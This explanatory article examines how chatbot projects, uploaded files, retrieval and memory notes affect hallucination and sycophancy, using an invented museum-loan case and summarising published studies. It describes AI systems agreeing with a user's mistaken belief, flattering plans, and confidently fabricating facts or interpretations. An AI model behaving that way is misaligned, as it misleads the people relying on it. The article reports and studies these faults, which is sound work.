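# Grounding chatbots in project documents and memory notes: effects on sycophancy and hallucination

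## What the arrangement consists of and the faults it is meant to reduce

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and write answers one prediction at a time. For work that lasts weeks, such as a thesis or an exhibition, many users upload reference documents and tell the chatbot to rely on them, to ask when a request is unclear and to mark whatever it made up. They also let it keep notes so that the work can continue from one session to the next.

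Users mostly hope this arrangement will reduce hallucination and sycophancy. Hallucination is stating as fact something that is false or that the supplied documents do not support. Sycophancy is agreeing with, deferring to or flattering a user more than the evidence warrants.

### The parts as a user meets them

The big chatbot companies offer much the same features under different names. ChatGPT's version is called a project, and OpenAI's help page, *Projects in ChatGPT*, describes it as a place for related chats, files and instructions. Users upload documents, called project sources, that the model can draw on throughout the project. Free accounts allow five sources per project, and the larger plans allow 40. Users can also save ChatGPT's own answers as sources, which then appear in the same list as the uploaded documents.

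The arrangement also includes standing instructions, which the software adds to every conversation in the project. OpenAI's sample instruction ends with "Ask clarifying questions." The model asks a clarifying question to settle what the user's request means before acting on it. An instruction to rely on the files is a request for grounding, which means basing answers on supplied documents instead of on what the model learned in training.

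Memory notes are harder to see than project documents. A memory note is a short stored statement from an earlier session that the software puts in front of the model in a later one. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, saves these notes as short topics while the user is still typing, so that a moved deadline mentioned in one chat is available in the next, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Each project has its own separate memory, and the user can open, correct or delete any entry. ChatGPT's projects also draw on earlier chats, but OpenAI provides no list of project memories. A user who wants to stop ChatGPT from using a conversation has to delete it or move it elsewhere, which is clumsy when only one sentence is wrong.

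Google's version, Gemini Notebook (formerly NotebookLM), starts from the user's uploaded documents. Woodward (2026) reports in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* that more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organisations use it. In the product's *Frequently asked questions*, Google promises that it will give no response when the answer is not in the uploaded sources. Experiments are needed to establish how reliably models do this.

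### What the model receives

Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, describes two possible sources of a model's answers, the numerical weights fixed during training and the context window. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including documents, instructions, notes, the conversation and the reply as the model writes it. The largest windows of current Claude models hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. However, accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers.

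When a user sends a question, the software combines the standing instructions, any memory notes, the project sources, the conversation so far and the new question into one long text. If the sources are too long to fit, the software uses retrieval, which selects passages that seem relevant to the question. In Claude, retrieval starts automatically as the files approach the limit, according to Anthropic's *What are projects?* The model reads the text and writes a reply. For the next question, the software sends everything again with that reply added.

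When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the software holds back the user's next message, has the model write a running summary of the conversation, and replaces the conversation with that summary. The model rewrites the summary as the work goes on. This replacement is called compaction, and Anthropic tells users that it may drop details.

Every part of the arrangement affects the model only as text in its context window. An instruction to ask questions makes asking more likely, to the extent that training taught the model to follow such instructions, but it does not prevent the model from answering without asking. A passage that retrieval missed has no effect on the reply. A memory note that records a user's mistake looks the same as one that records a fact, unless the text also gives the statement's provenance, meaning whether it came from a document, the user or the model.

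### The museum project

In an invented case, a curator preparing an exhibition uploads a loan agreement, a budget and a brief. Memory is on, and under the standing instructions above, the chatbot should rely on the files, ask when a request is unclear, and mark anything it makes up.

Under the agreement, the museum can keep the exhibition's main painting for 90 days. The curator believes the loan lasts six months and plans accordingly. This mismatch tests the project sources, since the correct figure is in a file and the wrong one comes from the person asking. It also tests the memory notes, because a note that the loan lasts six months would carry the error into every later session.

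The curator also asks for a work plan leading up to "the deadline", which could mean either the printing of the catalogue or the return of the painting. This request tests whether the model follows the standing instruction to ask. The model cannot tell from the files which date the curator means, and the files may make it less likely to ask, since either date is definite and well documented enough to build a plan on.

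The insurer's name does not appear in any of the files. If the curator asks for it, the chatbot should abstain, which means declining to answer because the sources or the model's knowledge are insufficient. This tests both grounding and the instruction to mark whatever the sources do not support.

Lastly, the curator mentions in conversation that the lender must approve every image. None of the three files contains this condition, so it will be lost when the conversation ends unless a running summary or a memory note preserves it. A summary could omit the condition or weaken "every image" to "images". It could also keep the condition but omit that the curator is its only source.

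### Hallucination

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" to mean a confident, plausible falsehood. They asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One gave a term from statistics, another an investment fund and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said that it did not know or asked where the letters came from.

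That definition compares an answer with the world, but someone working from documents also needs to compare it with the documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or reality. Its intrinsic example is a question about the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The word contains one D, but one model answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. It also mentions a common rival definition, under which a hallucination is any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt.

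The definition given at the start covers both comparisons, and an answer can pass one and fail the other. A model asked when the painter was born may give the right year from its training although no file contains it, so the answer is true but unsupported. An answer that is supported but false is more dangerous for the curator. Suppose that the uploaded agreement were an early draft and that the signed contract allowed 120 days. A model that answered "90 days" would be faithful to its source and would pass any check against the files, but it would be wrong. Grounding does nothing to prevent this kind of error. ChatGPT's option of saving answers as sources can also lead to it, since an insurer's name that the model made up could be saved as a project source. Making up the name is fabrication, the kind of hallucination in which the model supplies a fact that the sources do not contain.

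The usual explanation of hallucination starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even when every sentence in the training data is true. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Take a mixture, half true statements from the training text and half random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. A model that sorts the mixture badly must also write falsehoods:

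error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. The last two terms are small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Spelling follows patterns, so models can tell valid spellings from errors and rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each has one right date and 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, the team shows that if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The name of the insurer of one museum's exhibition probably never appears in that text.

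Later training removes many of these errors. On this account, the rest persist because of how developers score their models. Most tests mark an answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know" or a request for clarification, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains, and developers choose between models partly on such scores. This would explain why a model invents an insurer, or picks one of the curator's two deadlines and carries on.

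Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of it on all inputs, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it is not inevitable, because models can abstain. The disagreement looks smaller when the definitions are compared. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between a model's output and the correct one as hallucination, which, read literally, includes "I don't know". The curator, however, would accept "the files do not name an insurer" as an answer.

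### Sycophancy

Factual sycophancy is giving up a correct answer for a wrong one because the user seems to believe the wrong one. The standard test is to object to a model's correct answer and see whether the model changes it. A chatbot would show this fault if it agreed with the curator that the loan runs for six months, even though the 90-day clause was in its context window.

Social sycophancy is excessive approval of a user's conduct, plans or self-image, where no simple correct answer exists. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cheng and colleagues measured it with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 42% of cases, models approved of behaviour that the forum's readers had judged inappropriate. An example would be a chatbot lavishly praising the curator's mediocre exhibition plan.

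Agreeing with a user is a fault when the user is wrong and the model knows better. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum 18 − 12 as an example. A model that agrees with a user who proposes 5 is being sycophantic, but if the user proposes 6, agreeing is simply correct. The study included only questions that the model got right under neutral wording, so that ignorance would not be mistaken for deference. In the model's early layers, the internal activity for both kinds of agreement looked nearly identical, but by the middle layers it had separated, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken either kind with little effect on the other. Flattery was separate from both. A remedy that only makes a model disagree more would therefore be a poor one, because the model would also dispute a curator who correctly says 90 days.

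The usual explanation of sycophancy is that it comes from human ratings. Late in training, people choose the better of two answers, over many pairs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high predicted scores. If raters like answers that accept their premises, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and the adjustment then makes the chatbot agree more. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), this happens only if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the chatbot would produce before the adjustment.

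Two studies from late 2026 weaken this account. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the open platform Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in Community Alignment leaned slightly against it.

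Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared versions of three open models that their developers had published from each stage of training. The models were fine-tuned on example conversations before they were trained on preference ratings. By the end of that fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training, on each of three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These are small models, with three to eight billion parameters, and sycophancy may develop differently in the largest commercial ones. Still, the finding is consistent with the condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a model must already produce agreeable answers before ratings can amplify them. Human ratings probably add to sycophancy in some models, but they seem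 unlikely to be its main source.

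## How uploaded documents reach the model

A detail in an uploaded document, such as a 90-day limit in a loan agreement, can reach the model only through the context window. The software first extracts the text from each file. It can then place all the text in the window, retrieve only selected passages, or give the model a search tool. Many products combine these methods, and each can miss different information.

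### Placing whole documents in the context window

The simplest method is to put the full text of every file in the window along with the curator's question. The loan agreement, budget and brief might come to 40 pages, which would just fit in the free version of Gemini. 9to5Google's *Gemini details AI Plus limits, rolls out NotebookLM integration on iOS* gives that version's window in January 2026 as 32,000 tokens, or about 50 pages. With this method, the model receives the whole agreement, including any later clause that changes the 90-day term. Because it has received every page, it also has grounds for answering the question about the insurer by saying that the files do not name one.

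Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* says Gemini can miss details or connections in very large uploads, especially when the answer depends on many details scattered through the files. Models often ignore evidence in the middle of a long text, according to a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues cited in Mala, Gezici and Giannotti's *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

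Files can also be too long for the context window. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, then places part of the text in the window and relies on search for the rest. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, files totalling up to 110,000 tokens, roughly 170 pages, go in whole. If several files exceed that total, the software divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each file is left. OpenAI warns that these details may change without notice, and its guide still refers to the older o-series models.

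Suppose the curator adds 39 old catalogues of 100,000 tokens each alongside a 20-page loan agreement of about 12,800 tokens. In the first round, every file gets 1,375 tokens, about two pages. In the second round, nearly all the tokens go to the catalogues, and the agreement gets only about 160 more. The other 17 pages or so of the agreement can reach the model only if a search finds them.

### Selecting passages by retrieval

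Before the curator asks anything, the software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the software stores the vectors in an index. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the curator asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too, ranks the stored passages by how close their vectors are to the question's, and places the top few passages in the context window.

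A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector p. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂) / (|q| × |p|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the curator asks how long the museum can keep the painting, and the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8). Every vector in this example has length 1, so the denominator is 1.

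| Passage | Content | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The loan lasts 90 days | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| C | The address for returning the painting | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |
| B | The loan is cut to 60 days if the gallery lacks climate control | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |

If the software passes on two passages, the model receives A and C. It answers "90 days", and passage A supports that answer. But the answer is incomplete, and it is wrong if the gallery has no climate control. Checking it against the passages the model received would not reveal the problem.

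The numbers are invented, but a real system could produce the same ranking. Passage B is largely about climate control, which the question does not mention. Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, and a passage can change the answer to a question without resembling the question. Giving the model three passages would fix this example, but a real agreement might have a hundred passages, with exceptions in several of them.

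Many systems add a keyword search, which scores passages by the words they share with the question. It works well for exact names, but it can miss a clause worded "the Borrower may retain the Work" when the curator asks about keeping the painting. Embeddings are better at matching different wordings. Mala and colleagues tried adding synonyms and related words to each question, but dropped the idea because it brought only marginal gains and sometimes made the results less precise.

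Hybrid search combines the two rankings. In one version, reciprocal rank fusion, each search gives a passage 1/(ε + rank), where ε is a small constant, and the software adds the two results. Take ε = 1, and suppose the keyword search ranks B first, A second and C third because passage B happens to repeat the curator's words:

- A: 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83
- B: 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75
- C: 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58

The model now receives A and B, including the 60-day condition. This was luck, since B could have ranked last on both lists if the lawyer had worded the clause differently. Some systems also use a second model to rerank the top passages by comparing each one more closely with the question. Reranking can move a passage up the list, but it cannot recover one that the first search left out.

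### Letting the model run its own searches

In the newer method, the model writes its own search phrases, reads the results and decides whether to search again. After finding the 90-day clause, it could search for "early return" or "conditions of the loan" and come across the climate-control clause.

According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-series models in ChatGPT Enterprise search once per question, while o-series models typically search two or three times and can adjust each search based on the previous one's results. OpenAI recommends the o-series models for questions with several parts, but notes that they may struggle when a question needs more than three searches.

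Claude retrieves material from project files with a search tool, which lets a project hold up to ten times as much, according to Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026). Anthropic says answers are just as good in this mode, although Claude still uses whole files when possible "for optimal performance". In Claude Cowork, users attach whole folders from their computer for Claude to work in, according to Anthropic.

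Gemini Notebook combines a million-token window with retrieval. *Chat in NotebookLM* (Agrawal, 2025) describes how the software splits a broad question into several intermediate ones, retrieves and ranks material for them, and combines the findings into one answer. In June 2026 Google began giving each notebook a cloud computer on which the model can write and run code. *Do better research with NotebookLM* (Wuellner and Shafqat, 2026) reports that the upgraded system won 69.9% of Google's own comparisons with the previous one on large documents. That is a sizeable improvement, but a win rate does not measure how often either system missed a passage.

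Repeated searching helps only if the model keeps searching after it finds the 90-day clause. If it treats the clause as a complete answer, it will stop there, with the same result as a single search.

### How four products handle files

Google renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook on 16 July 2026. Woodward describes it as the same standalone product, so it remains separate from the Gemini app, although the two share notebooks. The file limits below come from Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook’s plans*, *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* and page on uploads to Gemini, OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?*

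| | Gemini Notebook | ChatGPT projects | Claude projects | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Retrieval when there are many sources | In Enterprise, text in the window plus search | Whole files, then a search tool near the limit | Files in the window |
| Limits | 50 to 600 sources by plan, each up to 500,000 words or 200 MB | 5, 25 or 40 files by plan, each up to 512 MB and 2 million tokens | Any number of files, each up to 30 MB | 10 files per prompt, each up to 100 MB (more for video) |
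| Outside knowledge | Not in ordinary chat, but newer functions can search the web | Allowed | Allowed, including web search | Allowed, including web search |
| Citations to files | Built in | On request, by instruction | None described for projects | None described for uploads |

These limits apply to how much a user can store, which may be far more than the model receives for any one question. Two Gemini Notebook sources of 500,000 words each would fill a million-token window before the user asked anything, so a full notebook has to rely on retrieval. Anthropic's March 2026 page lists retrieval for Claude on every plan, but its current general page on projects lists it only for paid plans. A free user may therefore run out of room where a paying user would switch to retrieval.

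Gemini Notebook has the strictest rule about outside knowledge, but the rule no longer covers every feature. Ordinary chat answers draw only on the user's sources, according to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, and each citation opens the quoted text. The newer experimental functions can search the web and work with or without sources. Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps* explains that the same notebook also appears in the Gemini app, where conversations can use web search and any Gemini tool. The curator could therefore ask for the insurer's name in Gemini Notebook and be told that the sources do not contain it, then ask again in the Gemini app and get a name from the web.

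OpenAI says ChatGPT gives priority to a project's chats and files, at least on the Plus and Pro plans, but its other tools remain available. OpenAI's Enterprise guide includes a sample instruction to cite the section number, section title and exact text behind each answer. Users can then see where a claim supposedly came from, but the answer can still misrepresent the cited passage.

### What "only from your sources" means

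NotebookLM runs on Gemini models, which retain what they learned in training when a user uploads files. Boston College's *Gemini Gems vs. NotebookLM* compares NotebookLM to an archivist with a box of files: "They only know what is in the box you gave them." The comparison fairly describes how Google wants the product to behave, but it is misleading about the model.

Developers usually restrict answers to the sources by instructing the model, training it, or both. OpenAI's sample instruction is to provide only information from the document and to reply "No information found" if the answer is not there. Training can have a similar effect if it rewards the model for following the supplied text and for abstaining when the text is insufficient. Both methods make outside facts less likely to appear in an answer but do not remove them from the model.

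The model also needs its learned knowledge to read the files. It has to recognise that "the Borrower" is the museum and that a clause about humidity may concern climate control. But the same knowledge can lead it to name a plausible insurer or add a typical loan condition that is not in this agreement. The wording of the answer may not show which parts came from the files.

Files can also contradict what a model learned in training. In their survey of recent work, Mala and colleagues note that systems still struggle when retrieved text does this. They add that methods for making a model rely strictly on the text can suppress useful knowledge and lead to misreadings. They also give an example of models failing even with the right material. Three small models were asked which other country the queen who launched the Danish royal yacht *Dannebrog* was queen of between 1918 and 1944. With retrieval,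 one correctly answered Iceland, while the other two gave answers that the retrieved text did not support.

### Where the selection of text fails

The most basic failure is missing a relevant passage. This is more likely when a user asks for everything the museum owes the lender, which involves many passages that may share little vocabulary, than when they ask about the loan term, which is mainly in one passage. OpenAI says its Enterprise system can struggle to summarise very large documents or compare several large files, and advises users to ask about one document or one item at a time.

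OpenAI advises that fewer, focused documents generally give more accurate answers, but Anthropic recommends adding all relevant files at the start because more context helps Claude. Anthropic's advice makes sense while everything fits in the context window. Once the system uses retrieval, the model receives only a few passages, and every extra file adds more passages to choose from, so OpenAI's advice seems safer for a large project.

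Retrieval also makes abstention harder to interpret. If the model's answer is that the files do not name an insurer, it may have received only a few passages that don't mention one. Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook* lists unclear questions among the reasons the product may not answer, and suggests rephrasing them. The curator should try other wordings, or look in the files, before concluding that the name is missing.

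Other errors arise before any search, when the software extracts the text. It gets no text from a scanned contract unless it first recognises the letters in the image. A table can lose its layout, so that the insurance cost ends up next to the transport heading. According to Anthropic, Claude analyses the images and charts in PDFs of up to 100 pages but only the text in longer ones. ChatGPT may leave out images embedded in project files, and OpenAI advises attaching the PDF directly to the chat instead. ChatGPT Enterprise runs code on spreadsheets, which suits adding up a budget but can work badly when the cells contain long notes. Gemini Notebook does not import footnotes or comments from Google files. If the climate-control condition were in a footnote, a search could not find it because it would be missing from the index.

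Outdated versions cause a different problem, because the wrong passage can closely match the question. Suppose the curator uploads both a 90-day draft and the signed 120-day contract. The two clauses differ by one number, so their vectors will be almost identical, and cosine similarity doesn't measure which document is newer. When a user uploads a file with the same name as an existing one, ChatGPT offers to add it anyway or skip it, so two versions can end up in one project. Gemini Notebook updates files imported from Google Drive every few minutes, which helps if the museum keeps a single live copy there. In the test version of Claude's new projects, one library holds both the user's files and those Claude produces, so a later search might find a mistaken summary of the loan that Claude wrote before it finds the contract.

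Users can reduce this risk by naming files clearly and removing old drafts. They can also name the signed contract in the question or, in Gemini Notebook, select it as the only source.

Even current documents can contradict each other. The curator may have written the mistaken six-month term into the exhibition brief. If the full brief and agreement are in the context window, the model has both figures and can point out the conflict. With retrieval, it may receive only one, and the curator's wording can affect which. A question about "the six-month loan" is likely to resemble the mistaken sentence in the brief more closely than the 90-day clause in the agreement. If the model receives only the sentence from the brief, it would agree with the curator and could cite the brief as support.

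## How much models still invent when given documents

Even when a model is given the right passage, its answer can include claims that no file supports. To measure how much documents reduce such errors, researchers have to ask the same model the same questions with and without the documents, because an error rate measured only with documents doesn't show how the model would have done without them.

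### The same model with and without documents

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful recent comparisons. It tested five models on 50 clinical questions whose answers were all in a 156-page German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. Each model answered both from its training alone and with five guideline passages that a hybrid search and a reranker had selected.

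Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the answers. It received the question, the correct answer from the guideline and the model's answer, with no label showing whether the model had used the guideline. It flagged any answer that made up specifics or contradicted either the guideline or established medical knowledge.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, without the guideline | With guideline passages |
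|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% |

Across the five models, the rate fell from 42% to 4%. On 25 further questions, it fell from 32% to 1%. The average answer also shrank from 484 words to 264, which leaves less room for mistakes, but the drop in the rate remained large after the team adjusted for length.

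Accuracy improved less evenly. On a five-point scale, Mistral's answers gained 0.94 points, while GPT-5's and DeepSeek's gained about a third of a point, which could have been due to chance. The two stronger models already gave mostly good answers, but more than a quarter of those answers contained something false or made up, and adding the guideline passages removed most of it.

This was close to a best case, because every question had an answer in the guideline and the search found the relevant material 92% of the time. Answers were also supposed to include the official grade of each recommendation where possible. A model without the guideline has to recall or guess those grades, which may have raised the 42%.

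The size of the effect also depends on who scores the answers. In an earlier round, three surgeons found hallucinations in only 1.3% to 10% of answers from the four open models without the guideline, and in 7.3% of answers from a custom version of ChatGPT that had it. By those figures, the guideline seems to make little difference. The team prefers the judge's figures, partly because the surgeons could tell which answers had used the guideline. In a later round, they guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, even with the citations removed. But the team had checked the judge against the same surgeons, so the judge may share their biases. The fall in hallucinations is probably real, since it appeared in all five models and again on new questions, but 42% is a poor estimate of how often models hallucinate in general.

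Unlike a medical guideline, the curator's files probably never appeared in a model's training data. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a closer case, using questions about a fictional world called Aventuria. Without documents, two models scored near the bottom of the rating scale, and the larger one did no better than the smaller. With retrieved passages, both scored far higher. When the larger model made things up without documents, it used names that exist elsewhere in Aventuria instead of wholly invented ones. A large model might likewise name a real art insurer that has nothing to do with the exhibition, which the curator would find harder to spot than a nonsense name.

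Documents help more when the model receives the right passages. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested 25 models on 104 questions and found that retrieval raised their average accuracy from 67% to 75%. A radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for only 48 of the questions, and accuracy on those rose from 68% to 81%. That works out to a rise from about 66% to 70% on the other 56, so most of the improvement came from the 48 questions with relevant text.

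Giving a model the wrong documents can be worse than giving it none. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tested a system that writes chest X-ray reports from an image and three retrieved reports about other patients. The study scored each report's findings with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a report misses findings or includes wrong ones. The system scored 0.201 with the image alone and 0.402 with relevant reports, but only 0.043 with mismatched ones. It repeated findings from the retrieved reports almost every time, whether or not they fitted the patient. If the curator's project held an old loan agreement for a different painting, a model could copy its insurance terms.

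Retrieval can also fail to help in ordinary use. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a study by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues, who asked three commercial models about using antibiotics to prevent heart infections. Retrieval barely changed one model's accuracy and made the other two less accurate. But the paper also cites a radiology study by Wada and colleagues in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations.

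Tests with web search give a rough comparison for harder tasks. *HalluHard* (2026) contains 950 deliberately difficult conversations on legal, medical, research and coding questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The model had to find its own sources, so it should hallucinate less when a user uploads the right files.

### A newsroom test of three products

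Most people use finished products, which combine a model with a method for handling files. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three such products, ChatGPT's projects feature, Gemini and NotebookLM, on a journalist's task. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They then put five queries to the products, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one for the arguments in one court case, with testimony, data and page numbers.

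The researchers ran each query with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which allowed only 100 files per project at the time. One researcher checked the resulting 40 responses sentence by sentence.

Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15) and 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini (10 of 25 combined). Errors tended to come in groups, with affected responses averaging four for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT.

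The errors were often confident interpretations that the documents did not support, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". Few were invented names or numbers. The product also dropped attributions, so that a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok became a statement of fact. In the museum project, the lender's conservator might write in an email that she thinks the gallery is too dry. If a chatbot then wrote "the gallery is too dry", it would be using real information from the files, but the curator would not know whose opinion it was or how far to trust it.

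Hagar and colleagues found that models mostly invented interpretations rather than facts, so a curator who checked only the names, dates and sums in an answer would miss most of these errors. But their conclusion that "Models don't invent facts; they invent interpretations" is too strong, because their own results include several made-up quotations. In one response, ChatGPT also presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that was nowhere in the document it cited.

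The gap between the products, 13% (2 of 15) against 40% (10 of 25), is uncertain. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.15, meaning that if all three products were equally prone to hallucination, a gap at least this unlikely would still appear about 15% of the time. One person did all the marking, so it is unknown whether someone else would have flagged the same sentences. The products date from July and August 2025, and all the documents concerned a single topic.

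The study compares whole systems, so it can't show why NotebookLM did better. Retrieval alone is not a good explanation, since ChatGPT also used it. Gemini received all the documents in its context window, about 923,000 tokens for the full set. The researchers plausibly credit NotebookLM's built-in citations, but they didn't test it with citations switched off. They also had no condition without documents, so the 30% figure doesn't show how much the documents reduced hallucination.

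The paper's response counts are also inconsistent. The methods section gives 10 responses for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, but the results section reverses them. The methods section appears to be right, based on the other figures. The researchers classed five hallucinations as "alarming" and report these as 14% of the total, which implies about 36 hallucinations. Multiplying the average number of errors by the number of affected responses gives 36 if Gemini had six affected responses and ChatGPT four, but only 31 with the numbers as printed. Either way, 40% of each product's responses were affected.

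### Questions that the files cannot answer

The files don't answer the curator's question about the insurer. Roig (2026) tested this kind of question on a large scale in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* He filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. Because the database defined everything in the documents, a program could score the answers without a human or another model as judge.

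Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on questions about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of documents. Some questions asked for facts that were in the documents. Others were traps, which asked about entities that appeared in none of the documents or details that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model got wrong. Roig ran each test eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word.

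With 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions, while the median model fabricated answers to about 25%. The table gives selected results, with each model at its best temperature for each measure.

| Model | Correct on facts in a single document, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 128,000 tokens | Fabrication, 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
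| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

A model's skill at finding facts was a poor predictor of how often it fabricated them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, but Llama fabricated almost 15 times as often. Llama 4 Maverick found more facts than GLM 4.5 Air and also made up far more.

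A model can have one of the two abilities without the other because they call for different behaviour. A model that always answers with the closest match in the documents will do well when the fact is there, but will fail every trap, where the fact is missing. To pass the traps, it has to reject a match that doesn't answer the question. If the curator's files named the insurer of an earlier exhibition, a good search for "insurer" would find the wrong company.

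Training probably explains much of the difference between models. If developers reward correct answers and give no credit for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues describe, a model can learn to find facts without learning when to abstain. Roig also thinks that training matters more than size, because model family predicted fabrication rates better than parameter count did. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. But family is only a loose guide, since GLM 4.7 fabricated 16% of the time, more than ten times as often as GLM 4.5.

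These percentages apply only to questions whose answers are not in the documents. If one in ten of the curator's questions is of this kind, a model with a 25% fabrication rate would invent answers to 2.5% of all the questions. The curator would not know which answers were invented.

Documents made from templates are probably more regular than a museum's emails and contracts, so real files could give different rates. Roig developed the test himself and works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. When he published, no one had reproduced the results with a different test. He left out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the products the curator is most likely to use. The results are stronger evidence that models differ widely than of how any particular chatbot will behave.

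### Longer files and longer conversations

In Roig's test, most models fabricated more as the documents grew longer. Seven of the 35 models tested at 32,000 tokens had fabrication rates below 10%, as did five of 26 at 128,000 and none of 11 at 200,000. GLM 4.5, the best model at the shorter lengths, was not tested at 200,000, so the result does not show that every model would exceed 10% at that length.

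The increase varied widely between models. Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate rose only from 7% to 10%, while GLM 4.6's rose from 7% to almost 70%, even though it officially supports that length. A few weak models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but they became worse at finding facts.

Roig did not separate the effect of length from that of having more documents. A larger collection contains more names and figures that resemble the missing one, so a model has more wrong answers to choose from. Long text may also be harder for a model to use in general. Both explanations give the curator much the same reason for care when adding files. The original three fit within the shortest condition, but a few old catalogues could take the project past the longest.

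Retrieval should help here, but it may miss the passage that answers the question. Changing the temperature would help much less. In just over half of Roig's combinations of model, length and hardware, models fabricated less at a higher temperature than at zero, the setting people often recommend for factual work. The difference was often small.

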